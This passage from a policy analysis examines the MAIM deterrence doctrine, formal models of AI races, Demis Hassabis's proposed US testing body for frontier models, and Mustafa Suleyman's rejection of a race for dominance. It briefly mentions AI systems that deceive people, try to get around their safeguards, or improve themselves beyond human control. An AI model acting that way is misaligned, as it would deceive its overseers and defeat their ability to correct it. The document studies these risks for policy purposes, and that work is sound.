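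This answers part of the criticism, since a preventive threat doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. The point about anonymity is weaker, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild sabotage to signal that a project has gone too far. A government that doesn't know who attacked it cannot know who objects to its project or with whom to negotiate, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

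### What rivals could see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state could misjudge a rival's progress in either direction. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might overlook a new way of designing AI models and find out too late that China had reached superintelligence. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published both Arnold's critique and Hendrycks's reply.

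Spies can count datacentres and chips more easily than they can judge ideas. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also points out that many companies work on advanced AI, some at several sites, and that a government might spread false information to appear further behind than it is. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress may steal its secrets.

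Abecassis found a circularity in the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it may need the inspections to detect it. He thought a state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI work, but that this would be much closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to a mistaken attack, but they think any race for superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. Their proposals at least include inspections and regular talks. They also dispute that recursive self-improvement might finish within days, before anyone could react, and say most projections put it at months to years.

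They are right that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the danger of a mistaken attack. But a doctrine under which governments sabotage suspicious projects could make such attacks more likely, at least until inspections begin.

Deterrence may need less visibility than Arnold supposes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of agreements to restrain AI, treats detection as random. If investigators make findings at an average rate of *m* per month, and a state that cheats has *w* months in which discovery would still matter, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). In the model's main example, a 32 percent chance is just enough to make cheating no more attractive than cooperating. At that threshold, investigators would take 31 months on average to find a violation, which implies a window of about a year.

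At that threshold, though, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That rate might be tolerable for a fishing quota, but a single undetected superintelligence project could be decisive. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent, investigators would have to work about six times as fast and find a violation about every five months. The model also assumes that the other side responds effectively to any violation it finds. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because both states racing is also a stable outcome.

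### Where to draw the line

Detection is only useful if states know what to look for. Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing the line, rivals must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is.

AI development has no obvious place to draw such a line. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state progresses so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. Abecassis adds that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they often make it more capable after its main training. A model intended for writing software will probably also be useful for AI research.

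Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific line: they would regard disruption as justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Courts also enforce laws with inexact standards, such as a requirement to act "reasonably". *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than if it knew that nobody would shoot.

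These examples show that people can respect a vague threat, but they differ from AI research because a blackout or a drone in foreign airspace is easy to recognize. If AI systems went from doing 80 percent of a company's research to 90 percent and then 99 percent, outsiders might not be able to tell when the company had crossed the line, and its own managers might disagree.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacentres. Both are easier to monitor, and there would be time to respond to a violation. But the world would give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help states commit to earlier lines if recursive self-improvement came too late to serve as a warning. But a strict limit on computing power would conflict with their co-author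 Schmidt's campaign for more datacentres.

### Hidden, dispersed and fortified projects

A determined state could try to protect its project from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it might build datacentres underground or spread a model's training over many sites, so that no single attack would stop the project. The state could also move the work elsewhere after an attack.

Protecting an AI project against sabotage would be difficult at present. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that guarding against every kind of sabotage would take more time and effort than a state in a race could easily spare. Delaney agrees that computing power is still concentrated and fairly easy to disrupt, and thinks the delay from protecting it might let a rival catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that fortified its project and refused all requests for inspection would reveal its intentions, and that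 others could then consider stronger measures.

The last point assumes that rivals can tell an aggressor from a cautious owner, which will often be hard, since any company with valuable software has reason to protect it from thieves. The argument from concentration is stronger but may not hold for long. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, or to train them efficiently across distant sites, the targets will become smaller and harder to find. The original paper suggests that AI-assisted inspections could help then. Arnold objects that these tools don't yet exist and may arrive too late.

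*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, considers what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles, which the paper calls a "dangerously unstable situation". A worried government could no longer use covert sabotage as a warning, so it would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country.

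### Would sabotage only cause delay?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a project for good. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one after an attack. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. In tabletop exercises he took part in, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He calls this a limited sample, and players in a game have less to lose than governments do.

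Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argued that a government loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try to continue.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values success at 100 and must spend 10 on an attempt. If sabotage stops the project 60 percent of the time, the expected value of an attempt is 40 minus 10, or 30, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage alone will deter it only if it works more than 90 percent of the time. At 60 percent, the attackers must also threaten further losses that average more than 30. In practice that means threatening to attack things other than the AI project, and Abecassis warns that such punishment is far more likely to lead to war.

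Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection that could otherwise go to research. If rivals threatened to sabotage recursive self-improvement more than other methods, developers might choose a safer method. Early, limited attacks would also show how seriously rivals took the matter. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it understood how others would respond.

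This is a reasonable defence of a smaller claim. Slowing a race and steering it away from its most dangerous methods would be worthwhile, and a delay might let a rival catch up, which would remove much of its reason to attack. But the original argument was that states would give up bids for dominance because they expected to fail. That requires either very reliable sabotage or governments that are very reluctant to gamble. Abecassis allows for the second, since leaders often avoid a large risk of failure even when the average outcome favours taking it, but he also thinks fear of a rival could make them unusually willing to take risks.

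### Could a strike start a war?

A threat to sabotage a nuclear power's AI project works only if it stays credible when that country threatens to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation and hiding the state of its AI projects. The two critics call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

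Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates the danger of war. The RAND researchers had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to a bid for total dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect a clear escalation ladder and regular communication to make a rash attack less likely. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

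*Superintelligence Strategy* cites America's nuclear threat against destructive cyberattacks as evidence that a vague threat can deter. This example is a problem for the paper's argument, because if the threat has helped to keep foreign hackers from shutting down the power grid, it should also make China hesitate to attack American datacentres. Spying and small, deniable acts of sabotage would probably remain possible. But a project that survived those would have to be stopped by stronger attacks, which the threat of American retaliation is most likely to deter.

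Fear could instead push governments to attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first. An existing crisis would make this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Delaney thinks that once the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American AI facilities would seem much less outlandish.

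### What formal models find

Researchers have also studied these choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In such a game, both players would do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to act against the other no matter what the other does. In Root's version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

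Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is especially discouraging, because repetition often helps cooperation in simpler games by letting players punish a cheat in the next round. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other actors.

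In this model, much as in the exercises Abecassis described, states carry out sabotage, and the threat of it does not keep the peace. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. That claim is too broad, because the outcome depends on the gains and losses one assumes. Root's game does have an equilibrium, in which both sides constantly sabotage each other.

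Whether shared danger can restrain a race depends on when the players choose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon built a model for RAND in which two states decide whether to accelerate, weighing the benefits of being first against the risks. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first, because each state then prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Roussel (2026) likewise argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

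*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is more pessimistic because it models a race that has already begun. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both sides equally. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that whoever deploys AGI first has a 50 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 50 minus 500, or −450. Waiting while the rival deploys is worse, at −500, because the waiting side faces the same risk with no chance of the gain.

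Deploying first is therefore better by 50. If the disaster means a loss of 10,000 instead, the values become −4,950 and −5,000. The difference is still 50, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which rational players deploy despite an expected loss, and this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. MAD relies on the opposite intuition, that a large enough catastrophe will make both sides hold back.

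This result depends on the assumption that a state can't stop its rival by waiting, but a state could also try sabotage. If a state in the example could reliably prevent its rival's deployment without losing much itself, and deployed nothing of its own, it would avoid the expected loss of 500. The fear that doesn't restrain a state's own project would then give it a strong reason to attack its rival's. But if sabotage fails or provokes a war, the state is back in the race with a more hostile rival.

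Tan's remedies change the rewards. One is liability, which penalizes whoever deploys an unsafe system. Another is sharing the prize. If the two sides in the example split the 100 equally, deploying first and waiting would both be worth −475, and neither side would have a reason to hurry. This supports the hope, expressed in the paper, that rivals will eventually agree to share the benefits, though each would have to believe that the winner would keep its word.

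### Would governments act this way?

In his review, Delaney estimates the probability of the main steps of the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

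The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. The two countries would then be in an open confrontation over AI with no agreed way to end it. All these numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM could fail by being ignored or by leading to the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

Delaney gives reasons why China might not act. Influential people there seem more doubtful than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might also expect to copy or steal American advances quickly enough to avoid being dominated. Hendrycks and Khoja think that military analysts in both countries already understand the stakes. They also think that opinion can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

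In April 2025, neither the United States nor China appeared to be practising MAIM. Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, states were not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, says that both governments issued formal statements of intent on AI that July and reached opposite conclusions. It criticizes both governments for treating AI like a weapon that inspectors could count and limit, and says that China, which is behind, would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it sped up. American officials who share that suspicion would be reluctant to let Chinese threats limit their AI projects.

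Washington could also try to make China less afraid. Delaney mentions designing American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. He doubts that the United States would accept this constraint, or that promises made before it gained a decisive advantage would bind it afterwards.

Two of the RAND researchers who criticized MAIM have since proposed other approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience, and notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. Mueller and David Frelinger focus on resilience. They would have the United States prepare its defences and its AI industry for sudden advances by an adversary, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Better defences would give a government less reason to strike first, though they would do little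 about a superintelligence that escaped human control.

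## What does Demis Hassabis propose instead of a race?

Demis Hassabis wants governments to agree on common safety rules, whereas MAIM depends on their fear of sabotage. In early 2025 he asked for such rules only in general terms, but by July 2026 he had a plan for an American body to develop and apply them.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and continued to lead it after Google bought it in 2014. He won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AI. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026).

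### Warnings in Paris, London and Davos

At the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis said that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. He thought rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and he saw the weak international response to climate change as a bad sign. He had no specific plan for bringing governments together, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*.

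He repeated the point at a London festival on 2 June 2025. Because many countries research AI or host datacentres, he said, no rule would mean much without international cooperation, which looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". He also asked for regulation that could adapt as the technology and its problems changed. AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* notes that 58 countries, including China, had supported a call for closer coordination at the Paris summit. Britain, Hassabis's own country, and the United States, his employer's, had refused to sign. China gave up little by signing, since the text contained no enforceable commitments.

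At Davos, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Switzerland, Hassabis called on 20 January 2026 for an international understanding on minimum safety standards for deploying AI. He gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade, but thought even that might be too fast for society to adjust and that a slightly slower pace would be better. Dario Amodei, who shared the stage with him, expected something similar to AGI within a year or two, but agreed that he would prefer Hassabis's slower timetable.

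Amodei and Hassabis differed on how to slow down. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei wanted to stop sales of advanced chips to China. That would leave his company and Hassabis's to work out a slowdown between themselves, which he was confident they could do. Hassabis did not discuss chips. He said that researchers could solve the technical problem of safety if they had enough time and the best minds worked together, but that competing projects would make it much harder.

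That same month Hassabis said he would support a pause in AI development if everybody else took part. He thought it would be useless for one company, one nation or even the whole West to stop alone. The rest of the world would have to accept at least some minimum standards. Nobody expected that to happen soon, so his support required nothing of Google. The remark still matters because it commits him to the view that restraint by one side alone will not work.

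Hassabis also said that he sometimes talked about setting up an international equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, so that scientists could take the last steps towards AGI with proper rigour. The moderator at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, said such an organization was "a million years from where we are". In April, Hassabis told a London audience that the safe arrival of AGI mattered more to him than the commercial race. He wanted more international coordination but called it very hard in the current political climate, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*.

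### What CERN and the atomic agency do

European governments founded CERN near Geneva in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. CERN cannot stop a country from building its own accelerator, and several have built one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and publishes safety standards. Its inspectors also visit nuclear sites to check that governments have not diverted material to weapons. The agency cannot punish a government that cheats, but it can report the violation to the United Nations Security Council.

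A CERN for AI would conduct joint research. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says that such a body would need its own datacentres, laboratories and high-performance computers, as well as staff to manage relations with companies and governments. It could also include researchers from countries with little computing power. An atomic agency for AI would inspect what companies and governments were doing in their own datacentres.

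Inspection does more to calm a race than a joint laboratory does. If the United States and China set up such a laboratory and each sent it good researchers, each could still run a secret project at home and would suspect the other of doing so. The laboratory might make important discoveries about safety, but only inspectors with access to both countries' datacentres could deal with that suspicion.

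The LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* recommends the atomic-agency model for AI and argues that governments don't need to settle every technical question first. The European Union passed its AI Act before anyone had defined all its technical thresholds. Governments also agreed on the Vienna Convention, a general treaty to protect the ozone layer, before they set limits on particular chemicals in the Montreal Protocol and gradually tightened those limits. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed the opposite order, in which experts would first show that their tests worked and governments would then make the tests compulsory.

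### The July 2026 framework

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a US standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for the most capable AI models. He is responding to what he calls an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", in which the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He grants that competition also speeds up the benefits.

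FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Hassabis likes this arrangement because AI companies could pay for first-rate researchers and the computing power for large-scale tests. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should hold a majority on the watchdog's board. They would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and would serve alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

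The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold score on each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The rules could apply to models from any country, including models whose weights anyone can download. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

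At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily give the testers each new model up to 30 days before release. The testers would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. They would test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. They would also check for good practice, such as hidden marks that identify AI-made images and reasoning written in words people can read. Hassabis would encourage the labs to publish technical details, protect their computer systems, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research.

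The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every three months at first. It would need the labs' help to write the first ones. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train a model to pass them without making it safer.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Developers would also have to work with the body to fix any critical flaws found after release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

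The table sets the proposed body beside the two international ones.

| | CERN | IAEA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Joint research | Inspecting nuclear sites | Testing AI models before release |
| Who pays | Member governments | Member governments | Mostly AI companies |
| Who oversees it | Member governments | Member governments | The US government |
| Main sanction | None | A report to the Security Council | Exclusion from the US market |

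The standards body is the closer of the two to the atomic agency, but it would examine products for sale in one country, while the agency's inspectors visit sites in many countries.

#### Strengths and gaps

A rule that uses test scores to decide which models to examine should catch a cheaply trained model like DeepSeek's R1, which a rule based on how much computing power the developer used might miss.

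Hassabis's plan to raise the qualifying scores as AI improves is less reassuring. A model that could help a terrorist make a virus might count as frontier-class one year and fall below the threshold the next, although it would be just as dangerous. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have advanced hacking abilities and help people make biological or nuclear weapons. The body could close this gap by setting a threshold for each of these dangers that doesn't rise as AI improves.

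A bigger gap is that a test before release comes too late for some of the gravest risks. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a laboratory. A company could use an unreleased model for months to design its successor before it had to submit either one for testing. A government that wanted a military advantage might never release its system. The slowdown is the only power Hassabis describes that would affect work at this stage, and he gives it half a sentence. He does not explain what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it, or how anyone would check that the labs had obeyed.

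Companies might also have too much influence over a regulator they fund. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, whereas a handful of AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's budget. An independent majority on the board would help limit their influence. Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

Hassabis published his plan soon after the Trump administration used an export-control order in June 2026 to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. With no established procedure to follow, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already described his plan to the administration, other laboratories and European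 officials, and he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

### What he said in the autumn

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Hassabis supported him. He thought that the details needed work but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

A month later he sounded more wary of government. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that politicians who rushed to regulate a technology they did not yet understand would almost certainly get it wrong, and that bad regulation was worse than none. He also said he now expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report on these remarks by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, presents them as typical of his caution about legislation.

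His objection to hasty laws is consistent with the July plan, which begins with voluntary tests for this reason, but it is harder to reconcile with his forecast. If AGI is only two years away, waiting until people understand the technology could mean waiting until AGI has arrived. Within those two years, the United States would have to set up the body, prove that its tests work, make them compulsory and persuade other countries to adopt them.

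On 30 November, two days after speaking to Hassabis and Amodei, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked for international agreement on four safeguards. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public must be confident that AI serves good purposes and is out of criminals' hands. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to produce an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

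Hassabis responded on 1 December by sharing Burnham's statement. He wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential both for managing AI's risks and for gaining its benefits, and that he looked forward to working with governments. His reply was friendly but general, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported it in *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026). Unlike the July framework, Burnham's plan would have China help write the rules from the start, because China belongs to the G20.

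### Is a joint project a monopoly?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Eric Schmidt co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks, rejects the idea of a CERN for AI. It calls the idea a "less-cited variant" of the monopoly strategy and compares it to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority and eventually give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place.

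They give the international version one sentence, and their detailed objections concern an American project. A project that China helped run would not frighten China in the same way. Whether "monopoly" fits depends on whether the project would stop others from building advanced AI and on which countries would control it.

*We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* proposes a clear monopoly, in which a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only organization in the world legally allowed to do high-risk research on advanced AI. If the great powers shared control of it, none of them would be at another's mercy, but countries outside it would have to trust the members. The consortium would still need inspectors to find and close illegal projects.

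Other versions are less exclusive. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, imagines a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that would build secure chips and datacentres together and agree on a plan for taking AI safely beyond human intelligence. While the coalition was still small, it could look to outsiders much like Amodei's entente, so much would depend on whether China could join early. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes a research institution that would study how AI systems work, develop promising methods into advanced systems and cooperate with universities and industry. It would be one more developer among many, so it would make little sense to call it a monopoly.

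Hassabis has not described his proposed international laboratory in enough detail to tell whether it would be closer to MAGIC or to the real CERN. It would be close to MAGIC if it alone were allowed to take the final steps to AGI. If national projects could continue beside it, it would be more like CERN, and the race could continue too.

Schmidt and his co-authors would also eventually accept a jointly supervised project, so they disagree with Hassabis mainly about timing. He would like scientists from many countries to be working together before AGI arrives, which he expects within three years. Schmidt and his co-authors think rivals will have to rely on deterrence to keep the peace until they are ready for such a project.

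The standards body would build no AI and would leave several companies competing, so the charge of monopoly does not apply to it. Excluding a foreign model from the American market might cost its developer money, but it would not give the United States control over China.

Their objection to a moratorium, that neither side could verify the other's restraint, applies much better to the body's power to coordinate a slowdown, unless Chinese laboratories take part and inspectors can check on all of them. Hassabis made nearly the same argument in January, when he said a pause by the West alone would be useless. A slowdown by American companies might still prevent an accident in an American laboratory, but by his own reasoning it would not be enough.

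### Would China accept American standards?

Hassabis calls the American body a starting point for shared international standards. It is unclear why China would follow. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the US market is the only reason he gives foreign companies to submit to American approval. A month before he published his essay, China called for a global AI organization open to all countries, as an alternative to one led by the United States.

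Market access is an incentive for companies that sell to Americans. US cloud companies would have to make sure a Chinese model had passed the tests before offering it to their customers. But a developer that earned its money in China could ignore the tests, and so could one that gave its model away, since people outside the United States could still download it. The American market would be irrelevant to a Chinese military project.

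The tests would also require a lot of trust. A Chinese company would have to hand over its best unreleased model to an organization that worked with US security agencies, which could study the model's hacking abilities for up to a month before anyone else saw it. No American company would send its next model to Beijing on those terms. The freeze on Anthropic's models in June must have added to foreign doubts, because Washington showed how quickly it could cut off access to AI for its own reasons.

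Hassabis has done little to make the plan look neutral. He and Amodei called for a US-led coalition at a meeting of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Beijing would probably be less interested in joining a system the G7 had already designed than in helping to design one.

To get around this problem, each country could test its own models, and governments could agree on what the tests should cover. Britain already has a testing body, the AI Security Institute, and Burnham has asked it to publish proposals for international standards. China could take part without giving its models to the United States. The two countries might well agree on tests for biological weapons, since neither wants terrorists to have them. But each would have to trust the other's results, and neither would learn much about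 systems the other never intended to release.

### Google's own conduct

On 4 February 2025, less than a week before the Paris summit, Google published new AI principles that no longer listed technologies it would not build. The list in the 2018 version had included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance tools that violated international norms.

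Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They did not mention weapons or the pledge the company was dropping. As part of the background to the change, they described a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments with those values should work together on AI that protected people, promoted growth and supported national security.

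Google replaced the list with a promise to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to consider whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Outsiders such as foreign governments could previously know what Google had said it would refuse to build, but now they would have to guess how the company would weigh a particular military contract. A year later, Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) confirmed that the revised principles still guided the company's work.

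Google also competes hard for customers. When OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google had a rival product ready, Hassabis responded, "This is war". At Davos, in the same conversation where he wished for a slower pace, he said his staff had recovered the intensity of a start-up and were getting used to releasing models "more and more quickly". When Alphabet reorganized its AI leadership in August 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the changes would speed up progress towards AGI.

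Hassabis believes that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground without making the world safer, so he competes while asking for rules that would bind everyone. This position is consistent and reasonable, but it also means that Google never has to slow down first. When he and Amodei agreed at Davos that a slower pace would be better for the world, Minton Beddoes replied, "you guys can do something about that".

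### How far does he reject dominance?

Hassabis rejects racing and has criticized it since at least the Paris summit, but his view of dominance is harder to establish. In the July essay, he does not mention China or discuss military superiority, including whether democracies should be able to defeat a rival's armed forces or disable its power grid. This omission does not show whether he opposes such an advantage or chose to write about something else.

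Hassabis wants democracies to lead, as he said in the February 2025 post. In July 2026 he said the United States should take the first step because of its economic and technical standing, which comes partly from its lead in AI. He supports staying ahead but has taken no public position on a decisive advantage, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors reject a strategic monopoly.

Hassabis hopes that the whole world will agree on the most serious risks and that everyone will have access to the benefits of AI. Unlike Amodei, he has not asked democracies to outclass autocracies militarily, and he does not propose to contain countries that stay outside his system.

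Hassabis's hope that the benefits of AI will be shared matters more to the danger of war than his safety tests do, because a believable promise to share the benefits would reduce a rival's fear of an American success, and the tests would not. He describes the tests in detail, including how often the body should revise them, but he has not proposed a way to ensure that the benefits are shared.

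## Which other technology leaders reject a race for dominance, and for what reasons?

A useful test of whether technology leaders reject the race for dominance is whether they think countries should stop racing for AI supremacy even if their own country could win. Many executives complain about the AI race, but some dislike only the word "race", and others dislike a policy that reduces their sales. Wanting slower progress doesn't meet the test by itself, since Amodei wants democracies to slow down and stay ahead. Neither does opposing export controls, since a chipmaker can want to sell to China and still want America to win.

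Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, both reject a race for dominance. Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, also rejects one, with a large exception for military AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has criticized the idea of a race but does not reject a race for dominance.

### Suleyman and the risk of losing control

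Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later started another AI company, Inflection. While running Inflection, he wrote *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) for the journal *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. They observed that the United States and China both saw AI as a zero-sum game whose winner would gain a decisive strategic edge. Each government feared the other's progress more than the technology itself, so both saw a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament".

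Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that AI could bring a large military and economic advantage, but they opposed an uncontrolled race because it could end any hope of an international agreement. They thought AI needed such an agreement more than most technologies do. Partial success against climate change still helps because every country's efforts add up, but a single dangerous AI model could do enormous damage wherever its developer was based. Even a country that won the race would be exposed to the mistakes of the most careless developer anywhere.

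Bremmer and Suleyman also doubted that governments would be the winners. They expected AI to weaken Western states more than it strengthened them. Outside China, a handful of companies decided what AI models could do and who could use them.

They proposed three international arrangements. A scientific panel, like the one that advises governments on climate change, would assess AI's capabilities and risks. The United States and China would accept limits that a third party proposed and policed, perhaps by monitoring advanced chips and datacentres as arms inspectors monitor weapons. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that watches for international financial crises, would respond to emergencies and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous model from the internet.

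Bremmer and Suleyman suggested that Washington and Beijing might use "interventionist cybertools" together to stop dangerous AI from spreading. This resembles the sabotage in MAIM, but the two powers would direct it at third parties instead of each other.

Bremmer and Suleyman did not reject export controls. They thought the sale of advanced chips was sometimes the best point at which to intervene, and that controlling such chokepoints had helped contain the Cold War arms race. They also wanted AI companies to help write international agreements and sign them, with governments keeping a final veto. Suleyman's company, Inflection, could have expected to take part.

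Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024. In November 2025, he announced a new research team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) and wrote that "we reject narratives about a race to AGI". This time he focused on loss of control. He argued that a superintelligence that kept improving itself would need containing "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to manage it. He said he had met nobody who had a reassuring answer about how they could do this.

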